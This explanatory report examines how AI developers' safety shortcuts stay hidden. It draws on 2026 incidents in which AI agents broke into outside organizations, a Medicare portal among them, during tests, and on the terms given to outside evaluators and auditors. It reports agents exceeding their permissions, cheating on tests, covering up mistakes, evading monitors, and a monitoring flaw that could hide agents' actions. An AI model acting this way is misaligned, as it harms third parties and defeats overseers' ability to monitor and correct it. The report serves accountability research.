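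In late September OpenAI also paused further training of its most capable models. Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during training on September 20, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Soon afterwards Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

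These decisions used up valuable time, since two weeks is almost a third of the time that a typical model keeps the lead. But most of them came after an incident had become public. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic had disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. The pauses therefore mainly show how developers behave once a failure is public.

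The GPT-6.1 Astra case is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI found the problem itself before release and outsiders might not have discovered it for some time. But the company was already under investigation in the Senate over the Hugging Face attack, so it had more reason than usual to be careful. An AI agent that exceeds its permissions could also harm paying customers directly, so the decision is weaker evidence of what a developer would do about a flaw that mainly endangered third parties.

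A company that pauses may also fail to persuade its rivals to pause too. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two developers that each have private warnings of danger. Each may suspect the other of exaggerating the danger to slow its rival down, and both may wait too long to act for fear of falling behind.

### Where the comparison with older industries breaks down

Aviation has millions of flights from which to calculate an accident rate, while AI developers have a short history and few major models, each different from the last. If the danger comes with each new model, a company that released 10 a year would need 300 years to reach 3,000 releases without an accident, which would be good evidence that the risk per release is below 1 in 1,000. Failures are also harder to recognize in AI. An engineer can measure a burnt O-ring, but it may be unclear whether an AI's odd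 behavior is a warning or normal.

AI developers also have few settled standards, whereas Boeing's engineers could compare their test pilot's slow response with an FAA guideline. Barkett and colleagues point out that in a new industry, a practice that would violate a mature standard can become the standard. This makes shortcuts easier to take and harder to prove, because a company can weaken a test without breaking any rule. But AI companies employ many people who study these dangers and discuss them openly, more so than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage.

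Boeing survived the cost of the 737 MAX crisis, but an AI accident could cost far more than the developer could pay. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion takes a shortcut that adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident costing $10 trillion (all invented figures). The expected cost to society is $10 billion, but the company can lose only the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion, and it would still gain from the shortcut if it saved $2 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that for extreme risks, a company's wish to survive probably pushes its level of care even further below what society would want.

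AI products also change much faster than aircraft. Boeing spent more than five years developing the 737 MAX, so the regulator had time to ask questions, though it asked too few. If an outside review of an AI model takes three months, the company may have replaced the model before the review is finished. Developers can also fix some problems faster. They can correct or withdraw a model running on their own computers within days, while the MAX stayed grounded for 20 months. But they cannot recall copies of a model they have published for anyone to download.

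## Which safety shortcuts at an AI developer can outsiders not see?

Outsiders can see when an AI developer releases a model and what the developer chooses to publish about it. They see little of the testing and training that came first, and almost nothing of the models a company keeps for its own use. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organizations' computers during internal tests or training. The public found out 10 days to more than 15 weeks later, and in every case the developer did not know immediately either.

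### Seven kinds of shortcut

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that developers' secrecy leaves safety checks largely to the companies themselves or to evaluators they hire to test the finished product. Many shortcuts happen earlier, during development.

The last column of this table covers four incidents from 2026: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, break-ins by Anthropic's and Google's models, and an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government website. "No" means only that none of these four incidents exposed a case of that shortcut.

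| Shortcut | What an outsider can observe | Evidence that exists only inside | Did the 2026 incidents expose a case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less testing time | Release dates | Test plans, logs and canceled tests | No |
| Selective reporting of results | The published results | Every other result | No |
| Weak effort to draw out dangerous abilities | Scores, and sometimes the settings | How much time, computing power and skill went into the test | No |
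| Training that rewards reasoning for looking harmless | Whatever reasoning the company publishes | The rules for rewarding the model | No |
| Internal use before testing | Usually nothing | Records of who used the model and when | Partly: an unreleased model led the Hugging Face attack, but during a test |
| Poor isolation of test systems | A break-in, if the victim notices and can trace it | Network settings and records of what the models did | Yes, at all three companies |
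| Unreported incidents | Reports from victims, employees or journalists | The company's incident records | Yes: Google stayed silent until a newspaper asked |

Outsiders don't know when a developer began testing a model unless the developer says so, and a model released two months after the last one may have been tested for five days or for fifty. The length of testing is also a crude measure of its thoroughness, because software can do much of the work. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company found three break-ins among 141,006 past test runs within two days of starting to look. Outsiders would learn more from a list of the tests a developer had planned and then dropped than from the number of days it spent testing.

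A company can report selectively even when every number it publishes is true. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model would break into computer infrastructure during a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get. The lower rate matters more to customers, but the higher one is a better guide to what the model might do inside the company. OpenAI published the comparison, but if another developer published only the lower rate, readers could not know that a higher one existed.

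Testers also have to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, a process AI researchers call elicitation. A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. OpenAI found that agents using an unusually large amount of reasoning were mainly responsible for the attack, so a test that cut them off early might have made the same model look much safer. Safety training can also lower a score, because a model may refuse a task it could have done. In the tests that led to its break-ins, Anthropic removed the filters and monitoring it applies to released models but kept the safety training. In some other tests, it uses versions without that training. Readers need these details to interpret a score, and they have to get them from the developer.

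Testing a model with its safeguards removed gives a better measure of what it can do, but leaves the isolation of the test system as the main protection for everyone else. A developer that doubted this isolation could test less aggressively, and its published scores would then look reassuring.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use software to scan that text for signs of danger. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, a model may learn to write innocent-looking text without behaving any better. The scans would then find less, and the company could sincerely report an improvement. A company could train a model this way by accident, for example if the software that scores the model's answers is also given its reasoning. Published transcripts might look harmless whether or not this had happened, so an outsider would need to see how the company had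 rewarded the model.

Candid reasoning helped OpenAI's investigators understand what had gone wrong in the Hugging Face attack, because some agents had written that the attack was arguably unauthorized before continuing with it. The company also discovered only afterwards that one of its training runs had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating, so developers may not know everything their training rewards.

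A model that a company uses only internally may never get a system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and their results. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems for long periods to speed up their own research, out of regulators' sight. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the people it harmed had no way of knowing it existed. OpenAI was testing the model at the time, so the case is not evidence that the company used a model before testing it.

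Poor isolation is easier to document than most of these shortcuts because, unlike a shortened test or a flattering choice of results, it can leave a victim outside the company.

### How long did the 2026 incidents stay out of view?

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Delay until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | Hugging Face | July 20 | July 16 (the attack), July 21 (OpenAI's role) | 10 days |
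| Three break-ins (Anthropic) | Earliest in April | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | July 23–24 | July 30 | 13 to 17 weeks |
| Three break-ins (Google) | May | Irregular, the company running the test | Late July | September 18 | 16 to 20 weeks |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19, Australian time | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | By August 12 | September 24 | 14 weeks |

The delays run from the first day of each incident until the public learned which developer was involved. Where only the month is known, the table gives a range.

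Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack, although its disclosure looks like the quickest. OpenAI says in its technical report that an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others in late May, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the same series of tests, and they advised that there was no need to stop. In early July investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, four days before the break-in.

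The leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA. It also makes it hard to say when the developer knew. When OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, some employees had known about the underlying behavior for about eight weeks. The company now accepts that some of the early signals should have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

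Anthropic had no such warning. In its tests, models were told to break into fictional companies on a network that should have been cut off from the internet, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines connected. Neither company noticed for months. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic tried to notify the three affected organizations on July 27. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

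Google's break-ins also happened in tests run by Irregular, and involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular said it notified "relevant labs" in late July. Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked about the incidents in September. These dates come from press accounts of what Google and Irregular said, so they are less certain than those in the detailed reports OpenAI and Anthropic published.

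In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent got into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

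OpenAI reported the breach to the agency on September 10 by emailing an address for tips from the public, and staff read the email the next day. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI for the delay but wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach too, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

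Hugging Face noticed the attack and made it public, which seems to have led to all the other discoveries. OpenAI then disclosed its role, prompting Anthropic to begin its review two days later. On July 27, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular warned Google at about the same time. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing older runs after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's own security alert on July 19 might have exposed that attack anyway, but without a public disclosure Anthropic might not have begun its review.

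Of the four victims whose response is on record, only Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before the developer told it. This is a small, non-random sample. The delays probably understate how long incidents stay hidden, because nobody can measure the delay for an incident that is still undiscovered.

### Were the developers hiding anything?

For much of this time, the developers did not know they had anything to report. Anthropic's earliest break-ins went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, and the company published its account six days after finding them. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack and disclosed the connection publicly one day later.

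Outsiders did not know about the Medicare breach partly because OpenAI itself did not know about it for 54 days. The company then took another 29 days to tell the Australian government, which took a further two weeks to tell the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account. OpenAI accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

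Google came closest to concealment. It knew for about seven weeks that its AI model had breached three companies during a security test, and decided not to tell the public. According to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Google argued that it didn't need to because nobody had been harmed, and compared the episode to a bug bounty program, in which a company pays researchers to report flaws in its software. The comparison is weak because companies with bug bounties invite people to look for flaws, and these three had invited nobody. However, Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities.

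A company that doesn't know about a harm deserves less blame than one that conceals it, but its ignorance still weakens self-regulation, which relies on the company to notice the harm its own models cause. If a regulator had asked Anthropic in June whether its models had broken into anyone's systems, the company could honestly have answered that it knew of no such case. A law requiring developers to report incidents would have helped only if it also required them to look for incidents.

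Some of this ignorance was avoidable. Anthropic needed only two days to find its three incidents, so it could have run the same search in May. OpenAI already used software to scan models' reasoning for signs of danger in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the attack. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI improved its scanning after learning what the agents had done.

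Leaving out these checks was a hidden shortcut, whether or not anyone at either company thought of it as one. An outsider who knew that OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning would have had no reason to suspect that it did not do so in some of its riskiest tests.

A company may also have reasons not to look for incidents in its own records. Suppose two developers each have 10 serious incidents in a year. One reads its records, finds eight and has to explain them to customers, reporters and perhaps a court. The other doesn't read its records and reports none, so the careless company appears safer. The industry body in Núñez Errázuriz's model can also be tempted not to look.

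People can also avoid knowledge without quite deciding to. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster had encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI avoided looking because of what they might find, and both searched a huge number of old runs once they had cause to. But outsiders would struggle to tell deliberate avoidance from an honest oversight, because either way the company would have no record of the problem.

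### Are there tens of thousands more?

In late September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models got around monitors and guardrails. According to Mother Jones, the report relied on unnamed sources, who said that most of the findings were not public and that the incidents had caused no known tangible harm.

The number is startling but hard to interpret without knowing what the companies count as an incident. A model making up data is a very different problem from one entering a stranger's computer. Many of the incidents come from safety tests, in which researchers may deliberately give a model opportunities to misbehave. The total also depends on how much a company searches. If OpenAI had found 50,000 incidents in 1 billion runs (invented figures), that would be one in every 20,000. So many runs can produce a lot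 of incidents even if almost all go well, though a low rate could still include a few very serious cases.

The report is better evidence of how much companies disclose than of how much danger there is. On September 16 OpenAI described six examples of unexpected or concerning model behavior, including covering up mistakes and moving files onto the open internet without permission. If even 10,000 of the reported incidents were OpenAI's, those six would be 0.06 percent of its total. The company may have chosen the most serious, the most instructive or the least embarrassing incidents, and outsiders cannot check which.

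Developers also decide how to classify incidents. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, but said it did not consider any of this a breach. That may well be correct, but a count of breaches would leave these cases out because of how OpenAI classified them.

Publishing every minor incident would make the important ones hard to find. Developers could instead publish totals by severity, the number of runs they searched and the rules they used to classify what they found. In aviation's confidential reporting system, NASA's analysts sort the reports, whereas AI developers mostly sort their own.

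### What can system cards and incident reports verify?

Defenders of AI developers can reply that these companies publish more about their failures than most companies do. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis that two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, released the same day. OpenAI's report included its staff's advice not to stop the tests in June. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had kept attacking a company after recognizing that the company was probably real.

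This compares well with other industries' voluntary disclosures. Boeing's test pilot result became public through investigations that followed two crashes, and INPO still keeps its inspection reports confidential. AI developers also publish system cards when they release a model, without waiting for an accident. But unlike an airline after a crash, OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, asking METR and Redwood to study only the events of July 7 to 13. Their analysis therefore did not cover the warnings of May and June, and the public account of how OpenAI handled those warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

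A system card can describe every test it includes accurately and still mislead readers. Outsiders can check whether its results are consistent with each other and with the company's safety framework, and they can repeat some of the tests once the model is available. But they cannot tell whether the company left out results from other tests, how hard it tried to draw out dangerous abilities, or whether it changed the model after testing. They also learn nothing about models that never get a card.

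Even a score that the company reports in good faith may mislead readers. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, and OpenAI's scoring software did not check how they got it. A published score from those runs could have counted cheating as skill. It also would not have shown that the agents had attacked another company, because the attack did not raise the score.

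Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, one of the three models involved in its break-ins, included results from two tests of how well models find new security flaws. When the company published the card in June, it did not yet know that some of its other cybersecurity tests had internet access, so it could not have disclosed this in the card, however honest it was.

Aviation software is more fully documented. Kierans and colleagues point out that its developers must keep traceable records throughout the software's life, which regulators can audit. Similar records for an AI model could include the original test plan, every run and its settings, and each change made after testing. An auditor could then look for missing tests instead of relying on a summary. Boeing's experience shows that important results can still be left out of what a regulator sees, but a gap in a required record is easier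 to spot and punish than an omission from a voluntary report.

Asma Shora of the University of Cambridge, writing in the Hindustan Times, calls for legal deadlines for reporting incidents, disclosure of serious near misses, and audits with continuous access. A deadline might have shortened the 29 days OpenAI took to notify Australia after recording the Medicare breach, but only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before that.

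## Can outside evaluators and employees bring AI shortcuts to light?

A developer decides what goes into its system cards and incident reports, so only someone with inside access can find a shortcut it leaves out. Outside evaluators found flaws at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, but the companies decided what the evaluators could examine. Employees see far more, but they have more to lose by speaking up. Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The company and the researchers disagree about why.

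### What do outside evaluators do?

Most outside evaluation has meant testing a model shortly before its release. METR, a nonprofit, studies how much AI agents can do without human help and the risk of people losing control of them. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that covered strategic deception and sabotage. Britain and the United States also have government institutes that test AI models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with both institutes as well as METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs, and that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model.

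Outside evaluators apply their own methods, according to OpenAI, so a company can't limit them to tests its model passes. But evaluators who have access only to the model can discover little except that the company's tests were weak or selectively reported. METR's *Updates* shows that by January 2025 the group was arguing that testing before release was not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only the company is using it.

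METR has since begun to examine the companies' own safety work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses.

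METR also reviews the arguments in Anthropic's risk reports. In one, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This criticism of Anthropic's argument does not show that the risk was high.

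### How much assurance can an audit give?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts check developers' safety claims using confidential information. Auditors would look at the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. They could read internal records and interview staff.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

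- Level 1 matches the best practice that existed in January 2026. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system.
- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and a broader view of the company, so they take less on trust. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

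A company that deliberately hid a shortcut might therefore still pass the best audit available today. But many of the shortcuts described so far involved no plan to deceive an auditor. Anthropic did not know that its test machines had internet access, and an auditor who asked to see the network settings might have found out before the company did.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend that an audit's conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change, since a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Several members of the group work at METR, Apollo or other organizations that might get more work if companies adopted the proposal, though the group also suggests creating a body to oversee the auditors.

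### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe in unusual detail the terms on which METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent two days in OpenAI's offices at the end of July. OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about gaps in the data, for a total of six days. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

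The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They first worked with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received another 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check whether anything important was missing, they took 100 random messages that agents had posted and looked in their records for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the records covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This is a good way to check a company's account because it doesn't rely on the company's word that the records are complete.

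The investigators could not run the unreleased model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. OpenAI removed from the public report some details of how it had trained and used that model, and limited the report to 30 direct quotations from agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR got neither access to all the models involved nor the ability to search the training data. According to The Decoder, it had said that a thorough investigation would need both.

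Within the period OpenAI had set, the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had requested. None of the questions covered how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, so the investigation could explain the agents' behavior in July but not identify which precautions OpenAI had skipped.

The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read much of them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and interpreted the records too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. An outside team that needs a developer's own model to investigate that developer is less independent than it looks, even if nobody at the company interferes.

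Wijk and colleagues also admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in the future, and that this affected some of their wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Few auditors would be this frank, and the admission shows that an evaluator can feel pressure from a company even when the company isn't paying it.

### The monitoring pilot

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an exercise from July 21 to August 11 in which another team, made up of a METR employee and a Redwood employee, looked for ways around the software that monitors OpenAI's agents. They could read the company's code and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They also estimated how much of the agents' work the software was monitoring, which matters because OpenAI had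 not been monitoring the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

In a pilot review, external evaluators found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring system that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to get past security limits and act with all of its user's permissions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, though the evaluators had not verified this.

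OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary more than 10 weeks after the exercise ended. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had been able to state whether redactions affected its conclusions. The evaluators in this exercise had no such right, so readers cannot tell whether the summary omits minor details, such as file names, or the most serious finding.

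### What is "employee-like access"?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access." Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues.

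METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic may ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of a model's internal design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may describe what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed.

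These terms should let METR look for shortcuts that no system card would reveal, such as canceled tests, unpublished results and models that staff used before testing. They also give METR a better chance of hearing about a problem in conversation, before it knows which document to ask for.

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. The company can therefore cite several outside evaluators even though their freedom to criticize it varies widely.

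### What did OpenAI agree to in November?

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff may ask for more access during the pilot, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refuses. A pattern of refusals could suggest where a later investigation should look.

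Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such a rule would have kept its findings on the main model behind the Hugging Face attack from the public. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so people with authority over the company would still learn of a problem.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether monitoring would catch it. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumors and makes it harder for employees to expose a shortcut by telling an evaluator.

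METR's first assessment concerns OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behavior. METR can set its own priorities within that run and test versions of the model saved during training. This could reveal whether training accidentally taught the model to hide its reasoning.

### Who selects, pays, publishes and ends access?

Four of these arrangements compare as follows:

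| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who decides what the public sees? | Who controls access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR, Hugging Face attack | OpenAI, by agreement with METR | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models | METR, but OpenAI could redact anything non-public | OpenAI set the dates and supplied the data |
| OpenAI, METR and Redwood, monitoring pilot | OpenAI, by agreement with both | METR accepts no pay for such work | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose this on their own | OpenAI, which had the evaluators accompanied on site |
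| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic, by agreement with METR | METR accepts no pay for such work | METR, apart from limited redactions | Anthropic, within the terms of the agreement |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | Transluce, with OpenAI covering computing costs | Transluce, apart from redactions and internal-only models | OpenAI decides each request, and the pilot lasts six weeks |

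The developers choose their evaluators, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Developers have less room than the plants did to pick a lenient one, because few organizations have the expertise and outsiders would notice if the best-known ones were missing. But a developer can still decide what each evaluator studies and on what terms.

Payment is a smaller problem than it was in Gujarat. METR's *Featured Research* states that the group accepts no compensation for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce is not taking payment for its pilot either. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. The company will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than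 $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

An evaluator that refuses a company's money still isn't independent if it needs the company's permission to do its work. The companies agreed to these arrangements voluntarily, and no known term would stop Anthropic or OpenAI from declining to renew one. An evaluator that loses access can complain publicly, which would embarrass the company, but it can't make the company restore access. A law requiring audits could force companies to let evaluators in.

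There is some evidence that evaluators do not automatically lose access when they criticize a developer. METR criticized Anthropic's risk report in May and received far better access in October. It published its account of the Hugging Face attack in August and signed another agreement with OpenAI in November. But METR is unusually prominent, so dropping it would attract attention, and a smaller evaluator might be more likely to lose access.

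### How small are the evaluators?

METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. OpenAI would take in that much in about nine hours at its reported revenue of nearly $70 billion a year. The free computing for the Hugging Face investigation was worth roughly $67,000 a day. A year at that rate would cost about $24 million, a third of what METR raised. Evaluators would therefore struggle to do much of this work without the companies' free credits.

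Anthropic compared its agreement with METR to the way regulators station examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that those banks get whole teams of examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says, and he expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents.

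He is probably right that they cannot review everything. But two people found a serious gap in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks, and a few engineers on a small budget exposed Volkswagen. A small team can deter shortcuts if the company can't predict where it will look. The team's freedom to choose its own questions may matter more than its size, as long as it can follow up on what it finds.

### Can employees reveal what evaluators miss?

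Employees often know about a shortcut long before outsiders do. Contractors exposed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom, and two FAA inspectors exposed the missed inspections at Southwest. An AI developer's staff know which tests it dropped and who objected.

Suppose 200 people know about a shortcut, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it (invented figures). If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87 percent. If fear of losing their jobs cuts each person's chance to 0.2 percent, that falls to about 33 percent. If each person's chance stays at 1 percent but the company lets only 20 people know, it falls to about 18 percent. Intimidation and ordinary secrecy can therefore each make a report much less likely without silencing everyone.

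Employees can also have financial reasons to stay quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he gave up equity so he could criticize the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of AI's dangers were not yet regulated.

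The letter asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. It also asked them not to punish employees who went public with confidential information after other channels had failed. Companies would find this last request the hardest to accept, because it would let employees decide when those channels had failed.

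California has since filled part of the gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. European Union law protects people who report violations of its AI Act.

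The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An engineer who knew only that her company had cut a test short might not be able to show that this created such a risk. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists or to evaluators such as METR. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 proposed broader protection, including for reports of serious dangers even when no law had been broken.

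### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on AI safety at OpenAI. Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. The three say they raised concerns inside OpenAI about possible new model designs that would speed up progress but make AI systems harder to understand or control.

The fullest account of the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. On September 1 the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused," but the company began looking for the source of a leak. It suspected the three employees of telling an outside safety researcher about its model designs and asked them to unlock their personal phones.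 Security staff saw that some of them had sent the researcher disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

Balesni said the company's investigators had named Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers on METR's investigation, as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

The three also deny sharing OpenAI's secrets. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. His post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), says that "talking to METR was my job." He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)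 reports that Balesni called the company's explanation a pretext.

Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to the email, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

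OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what they had described. The statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, also denies that OpenAI has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company gave few details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It later told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

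The public evidence does not settle who is right. It does not show who gave The Information its story, exactly which rule each researcher broke or whether OpenAI would have treated less outspoken employees the same way. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a real security complaint against someone it also finds inconvenient. The disappearing messages could have contained leaked secrets or ordinary conversation, and nobody can now check which.

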